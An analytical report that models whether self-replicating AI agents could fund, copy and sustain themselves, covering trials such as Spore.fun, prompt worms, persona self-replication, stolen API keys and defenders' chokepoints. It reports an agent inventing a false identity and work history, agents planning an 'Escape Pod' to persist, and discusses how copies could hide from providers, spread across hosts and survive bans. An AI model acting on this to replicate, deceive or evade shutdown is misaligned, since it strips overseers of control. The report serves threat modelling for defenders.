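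Chopra's *Asking agents to make money to survive* tested two agents in a simulated internet, where each had to earn money before it ran out of tokens. Neither earned anything. The agent with 10,000 tokens kept to lawful methods, while the agent with a million invented an identity and claimed work experience it could not back up when it applied for a $120 job.

Another language model wrote the simulated websites' responses, so the result is weak evidence of what the agents would earn from real customers. Both agents also concluded that they were in a simulation, which may have affected their behavior.

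### Raising money from speculators

Spore.fun, launched in December 2024, is the clearest case of AI agents that both raised money and reproduced. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X and paid for computing power out of its treasury. When a token's total valuation reached $500,000, the software created a child agent with its own wallet and token. The rules required an agent to shut itself down if it didn't reach that target in time, for example within 14 days.

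*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) traces the family from the original agent, which had two children, followed by generations of six, four and one. Agents had an average of 2 children in the first generation, 3 in the second, about 0.7 in the third and 0.25 in the fourth. By May 2025 only the original was still alive, with $114,072 in its wallet, enough to last more than ten years at $30 a day.

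The trial shows that agents can raise money and start child agents without a person approving each one. But the money came from people buying tokens, often hoping to resell them for more. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that the first two child agents attracted large sums almost immediately. An agent that depends on speculation can lose its income when buyers lose interest, even if it works as well as before.

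The $500,000 target was also a poor measure of what an agent could afford. A valuation is a token's current price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, but an agent that sold a large share of them would usually push the price down. Spore.fun's birth rate therefore depended on how highly the market valued a token, whereas the birth rate in the wallet model depends on how much money an agent has left after costs.

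Human developers also helped keep the population going. Automated traders were buying up new tokens as soon as they appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers, so the developers changed the software twice. Hu and Rong consider these changes crucial to the survival of later generations.

A single backer can give an agent far more than it earns. The investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Terminal of Truths, an AI agent with a popular X account. At 63 cents a day, Sami would need more than 200 years to earn as much.

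The claims made for Conway Research's Automaton, released in February 2026, are more ambitious but have less evidence behind them. Its creator, Sigil Wen, describes it as a self-improving, self-replicating agent that needs no human operator. According to TBPN Digest (2026), Wen thinks automatic payments are what agents still need in order to rent servers, buy domain names and pay for their own model calls. Such payments would let agents spend money without permission, but would not bring them customers. Wen is promoting the software, and his claims about what it can do include no figures for what any agent has earned.

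### What remote work could pay

Tests of paid work suggest that a capable agent could earn much more than Sami did. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or drawing a floor plan, and human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the results. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the projects' total value at more than $140,000, an average of about $580 each.

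The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects when the index first appeared in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. The table compares the spending limit for each project with what an agent would earn per attempt if clients paid $580 for acceptable work and nothing for unacceptable work.

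| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard | Average payment per attempt | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $37 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $48 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 | $150 |

If every project used its full budget, all three agents would lose money. Fable 5 would have to succeed about 26 per cent of the time to cover its $150 budget. But the evaluators set the budgets high enough that most projects would not use them up. If Fable 5 spent $75 on average, it would make a profit of about $17 per attempt. At one project a day, that would just cover the $15 that a copy in the wallet example needs to replace lost copies.

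These estimates assume that the projects an agent completes pay as much as the average project. They also leave out finding clients, which the agents didn't have to do in the test and which Sami found very difficult. A freelancer who failed on five out of six projects would soon have trouble getting more.

An agent could avoid this by accepting only work it can do well, but it would need to judge its own results accurately. When the evaluators tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that people accepted. An agent that relied on such a judge would greatly overestimate its income.

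Newer models can probably earn more. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, including graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 per cent on average, but this score includes credit for partly finished work, which clients may not pay for.

### How much it costs to keep an agent running

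Sami spent much of its budget on starting sessions. It kept no memory between them, so it had to reread its files each time. On its fourth day, Sami reported that starting a session cost 73 cents and that 14 sessions had used $10.22, about half of its daily budget at the time. At that price, starting a session every half hour would have cost $35 a day before Sami did any work.

Costs depend heavily on the model and how an agent uses it. Qu and colleagues cite the developer of MiniMax M2.5, which says the model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $24 a day for an agent running continuously. They also warn that some popular agent software uses so many tokens that an agent can complete a job and still lose money on it.

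Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), bases this estimate on five benchmarks covering math, science and games of skill.

In one example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months. This 750-fold drop is unusually large. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold over the same period.

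If Sami's running cost fell from $30 a day at the average rate and its income stayed at 63 cents a day, it could cover its running cost after about 18 months. But part of that cost may be server rent, which might not fall as fast, and Sami's income is unlikely to stay the same.

What buyers pay may also fall much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that prices for the same model fell by about 10 per cent a year, and that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved. The cost per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models used more tokens.

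These findings are compatible with the 13-fold figure because Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu's cost per task also reflects how many tokens the models use. An agent can benefit from the rapid fall in cost if its customers accept last year's quality, but it may save little if it has to keep up with rivals that use the newest models.

### Why cheaper AI can also reduce income

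Suppose $26 of the $30 daily running cost in the wallet example goes on model calls and $4 on a server. A 13-fold fall in the price of model calls cuts the running cost to $6 and the break-even income from $45 to $21. However, cheaper AI also lowers competitors' costs and lets customers do more of the work themselves.

If a copy still earns $60 a day, it now has $54 left for new copies instead of $30. With a shared fund, the population doubles in 16 days instead of 42. But if competition pushes income down to $20 a day, the population shrinks, even though each copy earns more than three times its running cost.

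In this example, replacing lost copies still costs $15 a day. Lawful services don't have that expense and would break even at $6 a day. Rogue agents would therefore need three and a half times as much income as their lawful competitors to break even, up from one and a half times. The gap would be smaller if copies also became cheaper to create, for example because each needed less starting money.

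Data from the freelance platform Upwork suggest that AI is already affecting what such work pays. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of about 2.3 million contracts. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7 per cent in the work most exposed to AI. Freelancers' qualifications, ratings and work history also became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became better predictors.

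This could help a new agent, which has no reputation but can charge very little. It also means the agent would compete mainly on price, against rivals that can use the same models.

Small jobs seem to have declined most. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), Upwork told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts worth $500 or less. The number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market. An agent without a work history would have the best chance of getting these jobs.

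Demand for some kinds of AI-related work is growing, however. Huxiu reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in a year while average pay per contract fell by 13 per cent, so total spending on them rose by about 65 per cent. A market like this could support more agents even though each job pays less.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. But larger projects may be harder for an agent to win. Clients ask for expert experience in nearly half of the AI-related projects in IT and networking, according to Huxiu. They may also prefer a person who uses AI to an agent working alone.

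### What a new copy would need

None of the OpenLife agents bought a copy of itself, so the trial gives only a rough idea of the copy cost, K. Starting another agent on the same terms would take $600 plus the researchers' time. At 63 cents a day, Sami would need more than two and a half years to earn the $600, even with no running costs.

The agents designed an "Escape Pod" procedure that would let an encrypted copy of an agent move to a new host once the other agents agreed that the old host was dead. This would save an existing agent rather than increase the population.

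Paying for a server is probably easier for an agent than earning the money. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can control a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank account, and that some companies accept cryptocurrency for model calls and computing power. In 2025, *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, found that models could already navigate computing providers' websites, choose suitable servers and handle cryptocurrency payments. The tests often used simulated services, so they did not show that a real provider would accept an agent as a customer.

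Identity checks were a bigger obstacle. In one test, models had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a false identity document, and every model failed. AISI expected rapid improvement because better image generators had appeared since the test, so this result is a poor guide to what current models can do. An agent can avoid these checks if a person opens its accounts, as the OpenLife researchers did. That person's time is then part of the copy cost, even if the agent doesn't pay for it.

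An agent that pays its own bills may still depend on one host. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever controls the agent's server or account can stop it, however much money it has, unless it has working copies elsewhere.

### How long agents last

These trials provide little evidence about the removal rate, δ, because the people who could most easily have stopped the agents wanted them to continue. The OpenLife researchers could halt any agent but paid to keep all six running. Spore.fun's developers could also shut agents down. All 13 of the original agent's descendants had stopped within about five months, but the rules required agents to shut down if their tokens failed, so these shutdowns were closer to bankruptcy than to removal by defenders.

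Account bans are more informative, although they usually reduce an agent's income instead of removing the agent. When dev.to banned Sami, the agent lost a place to publish but kept running on the researchers' money. An agent with no backer might go bankrupt a few weeks after a ban.

The effect can be large even if the agent always finds new customers. Suppose a copy earns $60 a day but loses its accounts after 40 days and needs 20 days to replace them. Its average income is then $40 a day, below the $45 it needs in the wallet example, even though nobody has shut down any copies.

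Platforms can also make such accounts harder to keep. Hu and Rong note that X limits how often accounts can post and requires those using its developer tools to have a verified phone number. Since April 2025, X has also banned inauthentic accounts and behavior. Spore.fun ran its agents on protected hardware that kept even the machine's owner from reading or changing their code, but this could not stop X from suspending the accounts the agents used to attract buyers.

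## Which model fits which AI agent

A model of a self-funding population would have predicted that Sami would go bankrupt after its ban from dev.to, but researchers were paying the agent's bills. Four questions help in choosing a model that fits:

- What must an agent obtain for one more copy? It may be a vulnerable machine, a server, an account or another agent that will follow its instructions.
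- Does the agent take this or pay for it? If it pays, the money may come from the copies' own income or from a backer.
- Does using it leave less for other copies? An infected machine is no longer a target, but one stolen account can support many copies.
- Who decides to spend the money on copying? If a person decides, profitable copies don't necessarily multiply.

When an agent needs several things at once, the scarcest one should determine which model to use. The table applies the questions to five cases.

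| Case | Model | What to measure | Sign that the model doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worm that carries its own weights across home devices | Contact-driven spread | Vulnerable devices that can run the model, takeovers per copy per day, and how long copies last | Copies stop working when a company blocks an account |
| An agent that rents servers and does freelance work | Bought reproduction with a shared pool of work | Income, running cost, copy cost and removal rate, and how income changes as copies are added | The population keeps growing while copies earn less than the break-even income |
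| An agent that runs on stolen accounts for a hosted model | Contact-driven spread, with accounts in place of machines | The value of each stolen account before its owner closes it, and thefts per copy per day | Agents keep gaining accounts after thefts stop, because they are buying access |
| A persona or set of instructions that spreads through messages | Contact-driven spread, with agents in place of machines | How many other agents each carrier converts | The persona appears in agents that never received the message |
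| A fleet that a person keeps paying for | Outside funding | The budget, and the cost of running and replacing copies | The fleet keeps replacing its losses long after the payments stop |

Running ten copies of the freelance agent in the same market would show whether they take work from each other, which measuring one copy's income cannot show.

EternalSeedBox's run without income shows how easily outside funding can be mistaken for self-funding. Births had stopped by day 50, though extending the growth of the first 25 days would have predicted about 1,100 nodes by then. The program itself decided when to buy each server, so only the source of the money showed which model applied.

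### What a stolen account is worth

In March 2026, an attacker stole a key for running AI models on METR's account. METR (2026) suspects that the attacker found a researcher's hastily built website by searching recent registrations. The attacker then asked an agent on the site for its key and used about $600,000 worth of model calls in three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because the credits were free and the key had no spending limit.

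Nothing in METR's account suggests that the attacker ran self-copying agents, but the theft shows how many copies one key could support. If each copy used $30 of model calls a day, $600,000 would pay for 20,000 days of running, or about 950 copies for three weeks. The population could replace the key if each copy stole a similar one once every 20,000 days on average. If every key had a $600 spending limit, each copy would have to steal one every 20 days.

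Crawley and Tanaka consider their constant loss rate consistent with expiring credentials, which is reasonable if each copy has its own credential. But if hundreds of copies share a key, they all stop when its owner revokes it, so the number of keys is a better guide to the risk of extinction than the number of copies.

### Instructions that spread through messages

Instructions can spread between agents without any program moving. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Morris II, a worm made of prompts that cause agents to reproduce them. The prompts sit in a memory shared by several agents, and any agent that retrieves them can pass them on. The agents' owners pay for the model calls, so the worm needs no income.

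Suppose each carrier reaches 50 other agents before somebody cleans it up, and 3 per cent of them adopt the instructions and pass them on. The reproduction number is then 1.5. A filter that cut the share of agents adopting the instructions and passing them on below 2 per cent would bring the reproduction number below 1.

The spread of personas is harder to measure. In 2025, "spiral personas" on OpenAI's GPT-4o spread by persuading users to run particular prompts. But one model could also produce similar personas in many separate conversations, in which case a count of personas would overstate how far they spread this way.

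*Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) tested whether such a persona could direct its own copying. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to support the persona. With help from another model, this version specified example conversations for training an ordinary GPT-4o. The resulting model preferred the persona to six other identities, even without the persona's prompt, whereas the ordinary model had preferred the alternatives.

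The researchers also showed the original pairs of answers, one its own and one from the new model, and asked it to pick its own. With the persona's prompt in both models, it was right 58 per cent of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. It did even worse against an untrained GPT-4o with the same prompt, choosing the other model's answers 78 per cent of the time, so the prompt alone may be enough to make a convincing copy. The experiment doesn't give a reproduction number, because the researchers did not test whether the new model could make further copies.

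### Will profitable agents multiply and evolve?

*The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents that earn more than they spend can survive and replicate, and that those that replicate will evolve. Its example is a programming agent that starts with $50 and makes $10 profit on a job. When its balance passes $150, it starts a copy, gives the copy $50 and passes on what it has learned. Because the agents improve their methods deliberately, they could adapt much faster than programs that depend on random mutation.

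The argument leaves out removals. If every job makes $10, a new agent needs ten jobs to reach $150, and then five more for each further copy. Let x be the chance that it gets through a job without being shut down. Its expected number of children is

x^10 + x^15 + x^20 + … = x^10/(1 − x^5)

This equals 1 when x is about 0.91. If more than about 9 per cent of agents disappear during each job, the population shrinks, even though every job makes a profit. Agents that learned quickly might still raise their income enough to recover before they died out.

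Profit doesn't make an agent copy itself either. In the essay's example, the agent does so because its creator instructed it to. The essay does allow for competition. It predicts that agents will fill the freelance platforms until profits almost disappear, and that some lineages will then die out while others start their own software businesses or turn to fraud.

### Does cheap copying make much difference?

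*Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026), another LessWrong post, is about agents like those that run on the open-source software OpenClaw. About 50 kilobytes of text define such an agent, while a large model's weights may take up a terabyte. The agent can copy the text to a new server in about a second, download the rest of its software for free and keep using a hosted model.

The post compares these agents to computer viruses, but those that pay for their servers and model calls reproduce by purchase.

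In the wallet example, reducing the copy cost from $900 to $50 lowers the break-even income only from $45 to about $31 a day, because the copy still costs $30 a day to run. If copies lasted only five days, the same reduction would lower the break-even income from $210 to $40 a day. Cheaper copying therefore helps an agent most when defenders remove its copies quickly.

Critics in the comments doubt that the agents could cover their own costs. One argues that the most capable models are expensive and that cryptocurrency scams would not bring in enough to support many copies. Another points out that cryptocurrency payments are traceable.

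A third commenter expects the agents to have many poorly funded children. A parent could split one coin of the cryptocurrency ether among 100 children, giving each enough for about 5 million tokens of model use, instead of giving one child enough for 500 million. On average, this would produce more self-supporting children if each poor child had more than a hundredth of the rich child's chance of becoming self-supporting. It would also limit the damage from a single theft, but not from a flaw that all the children shared.

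eggsyntax identifies four main ways to stop such agents: hosting companies can close their servers, model providers can refuse their requests, financial services can cut off their money, and defenders can exploit flaws in their software. In March 2026, eggsyntax considered model providers a powerful point of control, because few companies offered models capable enough for long tasks. But agents could try to hide among the trillions of tokens that providers process each day, or switch to open-weight models.

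Guan et al. and the Palisade researchers have since tested AI worms directed by open-weight models, so refusals by the leading providers would not stop every capable agent. Agents that were refused would still have to pay for or steal other hardware to run a model.

### Does theft make earning unnecessary?

Guan and colleagues point out that when a worm runs on stolen computers, each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The worm also needs no commercial AI service, so refusals and rate limits can't stop it. Crawley and Tanaka likewise leave income out of their model.

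A worm that carries its own weights doesn't need to earn money, as long as it can find enough suitable machines and its copies last. This doesn't hold for an agent that relies on stolen accounts, because the company that hosts the model can close those accounts. Thieves can also sell the access they steal, and an agent with money could buy it. In May 2026, attackers who seemed to want money probed METR's systems, possibly for access to advanced models.

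Much of the disagreement is about where the model runs. Agents that use a hosted model depend on its provider, and those that rent hardware need an income. Agents on stolen hardware can do without a provider or an income, but they need a supply of vulnerable machines that can run the model.

### Agents that change their behavior

Code Red kept probing no matter what defenders did, but an AI agent could stop attacking until they relaxed. So a birth rate that researchers measured before defenses changed might be wrong afterwards.

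In the shrinking example, defenders remove a tenth of the copies each day and the reproduction number is 0.8, so 100 copies fall to about 30 after 60 days. If the copies instead hide and stop spreading, and defenders find only 1 per cent a day, the reproduction number is zero, but about 55 copies remain after the same period. The hidden population is better placed to spread if a new flaw appears, even though its reproduction number is lower.

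Births must still outpace deaths over time, whatever the agents plan. The objection is stronger against forecasts that treat today's rates as fixed. Crawley and Tanaka hold both the mix of agents and the loss rate constant, so their model can't show a population shifting towards agents that hide better. Researchers could test for this shift by changing the defenses during an experiment and measuring both rates again.

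Self-funding agents can plan too. An agent might spend its savings on copies immediately if it expected a ban, or hold on to the money if it expected a slump.

### Sellers and customers who refuse

The wallet model assumes that an agent with enough money can buy a copy. In practice, the agent may also need a server company, a model provider, a payment service and a client, and any of them can refuse. If each independently accepted 80 per cent of agents, 41 per cent would be accepted by all four at the first attempt.

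An agent that buys its servers may be unable to overcome a seller's refusal by paying more. EternalSeedBox buys all its servers through one marketplace, SporeStack. If SporeStack refused to deal with it, EternalSeedBox could not add nodes, and its existing nodes would expire with their leases, however much Bitcoin they held.

Qu and colleagues reply that central control would make self-funding agents less common but could not rule them out, because agents can spread across providers and countries. They also argue that agents need to be profitable only in a few kinds of work, or only some of the time. This is a fair answer to the claim that such agents are impossible, but a population with few willing sellers may still be too small or short-lived to matter much.

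One willing seller could be enough if it had the capacity. If it had room for only 500 copies, the population could not exceed 500, even if there were enough work for 2,000. Servers would then be the shared resource that limits growth, and an estimate of the maximum population based on the agents' income would be too high.

### When one decision removes many copies

In the basic models, each copy is removed independently of the others, but a provider can ban every copy that uses its service on the same day. This affects worms as well as self-funding agents if their copies depend on the same service.

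Suppose copies in the wallet example earn $60 a day and share a fund, so their population doubles every 42 days. They all use one provider, which has a 1 in 200 chance each day of banning them all. The average number of copies across many such populations still doubles about every 59 days, but only 16 per cent of the populations survive a year, and all eventually die out. The average grows because the few surviving populations become very large.

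A population lasts much longer if its copies are spread across providers. With one provider, it lasts 200 days on average before the provider bans it. Split between two providers that act independently, it would last about two years, assuming it needed 42 days to replace a provider that banned it. It is therefore worth measuring the share of copies that the largest provider could remove, as well as the removal rate.

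OpenAI's response to the spiral personas shows how effective one company can be. According to *Persona self-replication experiment*, OpenAI trained its models not to support the personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model and finally withdrew GPT-4o from its chat service. These measures worked because OpenAI controlled the model and was willing to train against the personas, and because other developers did not give them a refuge. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that there is "no single off switch" for agents that have already spread across many computers.

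Removing only some of an agent's copies can still help, because a smaller population does less harm and may fall below its critical size. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* therefore goes too far in advising against any measure that is unlikely to eliminate every copy. The commenter compares partial removal to an unfinished course of antibiotics. That comparison holds if the survivors escaped because of something their copies inherit, such as a better way of hiding, but they may have escaped by luck, for example because they happened to use another provider.
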